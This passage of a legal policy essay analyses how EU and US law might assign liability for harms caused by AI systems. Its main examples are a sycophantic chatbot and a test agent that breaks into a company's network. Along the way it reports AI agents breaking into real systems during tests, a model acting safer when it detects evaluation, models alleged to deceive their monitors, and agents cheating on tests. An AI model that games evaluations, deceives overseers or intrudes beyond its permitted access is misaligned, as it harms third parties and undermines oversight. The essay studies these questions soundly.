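Negligence law also often excludes pure economic loss, which is most of what a company suffers if a model copies its files without damaging them. The Philadelphia police could perhaps claim wasted working time as a loss, but American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the ordinary cost of public services.

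Laws against hacking are hard to apply to AI agents because they were written for human hackers. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. However, it generally requires intentional access, and people running a security test intend the model to break into only a simulated target. The statute also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. EU law has a similar gap. A 2013 directive makes a company liable if poor supervision allowed "a person under its authority" to commit a computer crime for its benefit, and an AI agent is not a person. These laws would apply more easily if staff saw that an agent had reached a real system and let it continue.

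Public nuisance law avoids some of these problems, because the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to break into anything, or what the break-in cost Hugging Face. But this law protects the public, so it suits a pattern of dangerous tests much better than a single false tip. In Europe, the AI Act might apply to some tests, and the European Commission's inquiries raise that question.

### A model that behaves better when someone is watching

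Suppose a developer discovers that its model refuses dangerous requests more often when a conversation looks like a safety test. Customers have been using the model for months, and as far as anyone knows, it has not harmed any of them. The model fits the definition of a deceptive AI system, since it systematically gives testers a false picture of how it behaves. But nobody has a product liability claim in Europe or the United States, because such a claim requires damage.

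The law has dealt with a similar problem in cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. EU law prohibits such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions, so an authority can act against them without showing that the fumes made anyone ill. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a car with a prohibited device lacks the quality a buyer can reasonably expect, and that this fault is not minor even if the buyer would have bought the car knowing about the device. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2023 that buyers could generally claim 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price. The same percentages of a €240 annual chatbot subscription would be €12 to €36.

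The diesel cases show that the law can treat concealment as a defect in itself, and that contract law can compensate buyers for it. But those buyers could rely on a specific prohibition, and their cars were at risk of losing official approval. No comparable rule prohibits an AI model from behaving differently in a test. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software to behave differently in tests, whereas a language model can learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. A consumer could still argue that a chatbot lacks the quality she was entitled to expect, especially if the company advertised its safety scores, but she would then be relying on the advertising as much as on the concealment.

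A consumer authority would take the same approach. A company that advertises a score its model reaches only under test conditions gives a false impression of the product, whether or not it knows this. In its complaint, California similarly alleges that OpenAI's models hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and presents this as evidence that the company's safety promises were untrue.

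The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a rule on concealment. The 2025 code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly. The code treats concealment as a weakness in the testing for the developer to correct, and gives users no right to a refund or compensation.

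Concealment matters more once somebody is injured, because the developer might argue that the best available tests had not revealed the danger. The PLD allows a defence if nobody could have discovered it. But researchers and developers have known for some time that concealment can make test results misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and a company that looks for deception in its own models would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

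### Is ordinary fault-based law enough?

Some of these gaps look less serious when the focus is on the company instead of the AI system. On this view, the law does not need a special category for deceptive or disobedient agents. People chose to remove a model's safeguards, connect it to a network and leave it unsupervised, and courts have long judged such choices. Fault-based law also covers victims that the PLD leaves out, including companies, and applies whether or not a product has been sold. The Hugging Face case supports this view to some extent, since California is relying on general laws that are not specific to AI.

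Fault is hard to prove from outside a company. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information and redacted letters. If a state with the legal power to demand documents gets so little, a small company would do no better. Some victims may never find out that they have a claim. The Philadelphia police had to wait for Anthropic to tell them who had sent the tip, and Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found that break-in, which had happened in January, only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

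Even with full access to the records, it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that detection typically relies on human inspection or another language model, and that both can be unreliable. The paper plants loopholes in test tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This lets researchers measure how often a model cheats, but it does not help a customer find out what an agent did to her files.

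Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it was. Before the incidents of 2026, a developer could have argued that nobody expected an agent to attack a stranger's computer during a test. Large AI companies can hardly argue that now. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not its full extent, so it may not help a developer to say that an incident was worse than anything it had seen. Anthropic, for example, described its break-ins as more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards.

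OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem is also only a partial defense. In a well-known American case from 1932, the owner of two tugboats that lost their cargo barges in a storm argued that most tugs did not carry working radios. The court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A victim suing an AI developer on similar grounds would have to identify the missing precaution and show that it would have prevented the loss. This is fairly easy if someone left a test network connected to the internet. It is much harder if the complaint is that the company should have trained its agent to report failures honestly, because even the agent that scored lowest in Gray Swan's tests still cheats occasionally.

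## Which reforms would change the line, and what would they cost?

Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington have proposed several ways to make AI companies answer for more of the harm their systems do. Two cases show how much each proposal would change. The first involves the man who lost €20,000 on his cousin's food truck after a chatbot praised the plan. In the second, an experimental agent that a developer is testing breaks into a hotel company's booking system, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent damages nothing, but the company spends €60,000 on investigators and new security. Neither victim can claim under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), because both losses are purely economic.

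### Easier proof: the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposed together with the new PLD, would have applied to fault-based claims outside contract, such as a claim that a developer was careless. It would have helped any victim, including a company, with any kind of damage that national law already compensates.

Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to get evidence and to link the fault to what the AI system did. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant, and she suspects that poor training data made it discriminate against her. Because the EU's AI Act classes software that selects job applicants as high-risk, Article 3 of the proposal would have let her ask for the relevant records and, if the company refused, go to court for them before deciding whether to sue. If she then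 sued and the company defied a disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the records were supposed to prove, unless the company could rebut it.

Under Article 4, if the applicant proved that the developer's training data fell short of the AI Act's standards, the court would have presumed that the poor data led the software to reject her, as long as this was reasonably likely. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss. The rule the developer broke also had to be directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, so failing to file paperwork would not have been enough.

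The directive's rules were weaker for ordinary chatbots. Victims had a right to disclosure only if the AI system was high-risk, and for other systems the presumption about causation applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The directive would not have helped the food truck investor. Recital 10 left the types of damage that give rise to a claim to national law, so a country that does not compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness could have continued to refuse it. Recital 15 also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person acted on it. The European Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than when no AI is involved. That reasoning is doubtful when a chatbot flatters its user, because the investor can show what the chatbot wrote but not which of the developer's training decisions made it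 write that.

The directive would have helped the hotel company a little, because businesses could have used it and it did not require the agent to be on sale. But an experimental agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the company could not have demanded the developer's records. It needs those records mainly to prove fault, and the presumption in Article 4 applied only after a claimant had proved fault.

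Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. The Commission left that for a later review. Member states would have had two years after the directive took effect to pass national laws, and the review would have come five years after that deadline. Even if the directive had taken effect in 2023, the review would not have been due until 2030.

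### Why the Commission withdrew it, and who wants it back

The Commission's staff updated the text in 2024 to match the final AI Act (Council of the EU, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

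The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying nobody would hesitate to hold the charger's manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development.

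Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) mentions that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin earlier that month. The division does not follow party lines exactly, since one of Jahangir's guests counted the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

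Kokalari is right that the AI Act regulates dangerous models, but the Act does not compensate their victims. The European Commission itself wrote in 2022 that such safety rules "do not provide individual relief". The Socialists' position also has a weakness, because the 2022 text would have given the hotel company little. Van Sparrentak's idea of covering tests would help the company more if the new act also made purely financial losses recoverable.

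Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. But only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest it is in no hurry.

### A longer list of harms: the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would end the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by classing every AI system as a "covered product". It would cover harms that product liability law already covers, including injury, death and damage to other property, and also emotional distress and "financial or reputational injury". The financial injury need not follow from physical harm, so the economic loss rule would not block a claim under the bill.

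The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill and lists incorrect financial advice and costly business disruptions among the harms AI already causes.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last would carry strict liability. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability just by showing that it never intended its chatbot to flatter anyone.

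The food truck investor could therefore sue for careless design. He would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that without it the chatbot was "not reasonably safe". An earlier, less flattering version of the chatbot might serve as the alternative. Because the bill counts financial injury as harm, a chatbot that endangers his savings could be unsafe in the same legal sense as a kettle that burns his hands. The bill would move the line between safety and quality further than any other proposal here. The American Law Institute's proposed malfunction test would still require danger and would probably exclude his loss.

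The bill would also bring some warranty claims into product liability. If a company promised that its research assistant cites only real sources, and a user lost money because of an invented source, the user would have a federal claim. Terms that unreasonably limit liability for such harm would be unenforceable.

The hotel company might recover nothing under the bill. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and its headings refer to harm to businesses, but Section 301 lets only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. The provisions on defective design also concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and the developer had neither sold nor distributed the agent it was testing. As written, the bill would help an injured customer much more than a hacked company, though Congress could correct both points with a few words.

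The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises concerns about fairness and due process, since a company cannot go back and redesign a product it released years ago. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, records no further step. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

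Other American drafts would keep fault as the test but impose a duty of care, which a stranger such as the hotel company might otherwise struggle to establish. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that would require developers and businesses that use AI to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a text that would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. A duty of care does not by itself make a financial loss recoverable.

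### Blaming the machine

A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the hotel company sued in California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had told the agent to break in.

The statute removes one defence but does not create a new claim. Humanoid Liability, a website on such laws, lists the defences that remain: the AI system did not cause the injury, nobody could have foreseen the harm, the claimant was partly at fault, or the defendant took ordinary care. The hotel company would still have to show that the developer was careless, and would still face the economic loss rule. The law does not help the investor either, because the chatbot company would argue that he made the decision himself, rather than blame the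 chatbot.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants other states to adopt a similar rule. Its model bill on product liability would also treat the developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers.

### Liability to strangers

The hotel company would gain most from the SAFE AI Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The hotel company is a third party and nobody intended the break-in, so its case seems close to what the drafters had in mind. Because liability would depend on the model's action rather than the sale of a product, it should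 matter less that the agent was still experimental.

This rule would not help the investor, because he was using the chatbot himself and its praise for his plan was not an action against a third party.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability. Prosecutors would usually still have to prove intent, unless Congress changed that requirement.

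Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would make developers strictly liable without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a €60,000 break-in.

### A regulator for the most advanced models

The SAFE AI Act would also create a regulator in the US Department of Commerce, as would two other proposals. All three, which Hashim and colleagues compare, would require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

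| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests models | Main condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | House bill, not passed | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not passed | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

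The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) described the original version. That version had Republican sponsors and aimed to avoid differing state rules. Trahan is leading the revised version, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined it. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

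The SAFE AI Act would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028.

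Such a regulator could have examined the developer's test environment before the break-in, and SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. All three proposals concentrate on the most advanced models and on serious dangers, so such a regulator is much less likely to look at how a chatbot talks about food trucks.

People disagree about how serious the danger must be. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a model's flattery led people to lose investments of $20,000 each, 50,000 people would have to lose their money for the damage to reach $1 billion. A model that can break into company networks might reach that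 threshold much sooner, even if its first break-in did little damage.

### The three designs compared

None of the American proposals gives a regulator power over every kind of harmful AI behaviour, but lawmakers could design one that did. The regulator could then order a company to make its chatbot less sycophantic without first deciding whether flattery is a safety defect, a quality defect or an unfair commercial practice. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act might partly achieve this for addictive design.

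| Design | The €20,000 investment | The €60,000 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate more kinds of loss | A claim if he proves a defect or carelessness, and that the praise changed his decision | A claim if companies can sue and the law covers tests |
| Make fault easier to prove | Little use where the law excludes financial loss or advice | Better evidence, but payment still depends on national law |
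| Give one regulator power over harmful behaviour | An order to correct the chatbot, but no money for him | An order to secure or stop the tests, but no money for the company |

Of these reforms, only a regulator can act before anyone loses money. It also does not depend on victims finding out who harmed them, but they still bear their losses. Making claims easier to prove would cost developers the least because it mostly helps people who already have a good legal claim. For the same reason, it does little to fill gaps in the law. Only expanding the list of recoverable losses would change who pays for purely financial losses, so it attracts the strongest objections.

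The designs would work better together in the break-in case. The hotel company needs a rule that covers its kind of loss, which the SAFE AI Act's rule on third parties could provide. It also needs access to the developer's records, which the withdrawn directive's disclosure rules could provide if legislators extended them beyond high-risk systems.

### What would it cost?

In its 2022 proposal for the directive, the European Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025, because companies and insurers could predict their liability more easily. The estimate is rather weak evidence because it comes from the institution that proposed the law. The benefit also depended on uniform rules, but the proposal let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

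The main objection to compensating financial losses is that the claims might never end. If one in every 5,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users blamed it for a €20,000 loss, the claims would total €2 billion. Many of those users would have made the same decision anyway, since Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments suggest that flattering chatbots do not generally push people further towards their first idea. The AI LEAD Act addresses this by requiring proof of causation and, for design claims, a better alternative. These conditions should defeat most weak claims, but only after the company has paid lawyers to contest them.

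Claims over break-ins are easier to contain, because an agent enters a limited number of systems and leaves traces there. The hotel company's guests and suppliers might also want compensation for delays, but a statute could limit the right to sue to whoever owns or runs the system.

Purely financial losses are also hard to insure, because one faulty update could cost all of a chatbot's users money at once. The Commission estimated that the PLD's reforms would raise premiums by 25 per cent, but that figure does not cover such losses, so it is only a starting point. Legislators could make the risk easier to insure by capping what a company owes for one event, although victims would then have to share the capped amount.

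Higher premiums have some benefit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before releasing a system. An insurer might also refuse to cover a developer that lets experimental agents reach the open internet.

Small developers have more reason to worry about some reforms than others. In a European Commission consultation that received 233 responses, most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. Making claims easier to prove had more support, particularly from small and medium-sized firms. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption based on size, and it counts someone who writes an AI program for personal use as a developer. The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, varied its duties with the size of the developer.

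Small companies can also benefit from liability rules, because many of them build their products on a large developer's model. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void contracts in which such a developer shifts its liability to its business customers.

More liability would also mean more overlapping enforcement. Under the AI LEAD Act, the federal government, the states and individual users could all sue over the same behaviour, and a new regulator might already have fined the company for it. A federal framework that The Fulcrum summarises would instead have Congress rely on existing agencies such as the FTC and the FDA, and avoid open-ended liability that leads to excessive lawsuits. But no existing American agency has clear authority over the safety of a general chatbot. Some overlap is justified, since a fine does not compensate the hotel company. A sensible rule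 would let courts take earlier penalties into account.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a very different approach, in which companies get immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This would reduce litigation and might make companies more open about their failures. But unless the law also set up a compensation fund, the hotel company would have to pay for a break-in by an agent that had passed its audit.

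The objection that contract law already handles disappointment is persuasive for an essay coach that praises every essay. The student can get some of her money back, and a company that owed damages for every missed scholarship would have to charge all its users much more. The objection is weaker for the investor, because the provider wrote the contract and probably limited its liability. Still, he could have asked someone else before risking €20,000. The objection is weakest for the hotel company, which had no contract with the developer and did not know about the test.
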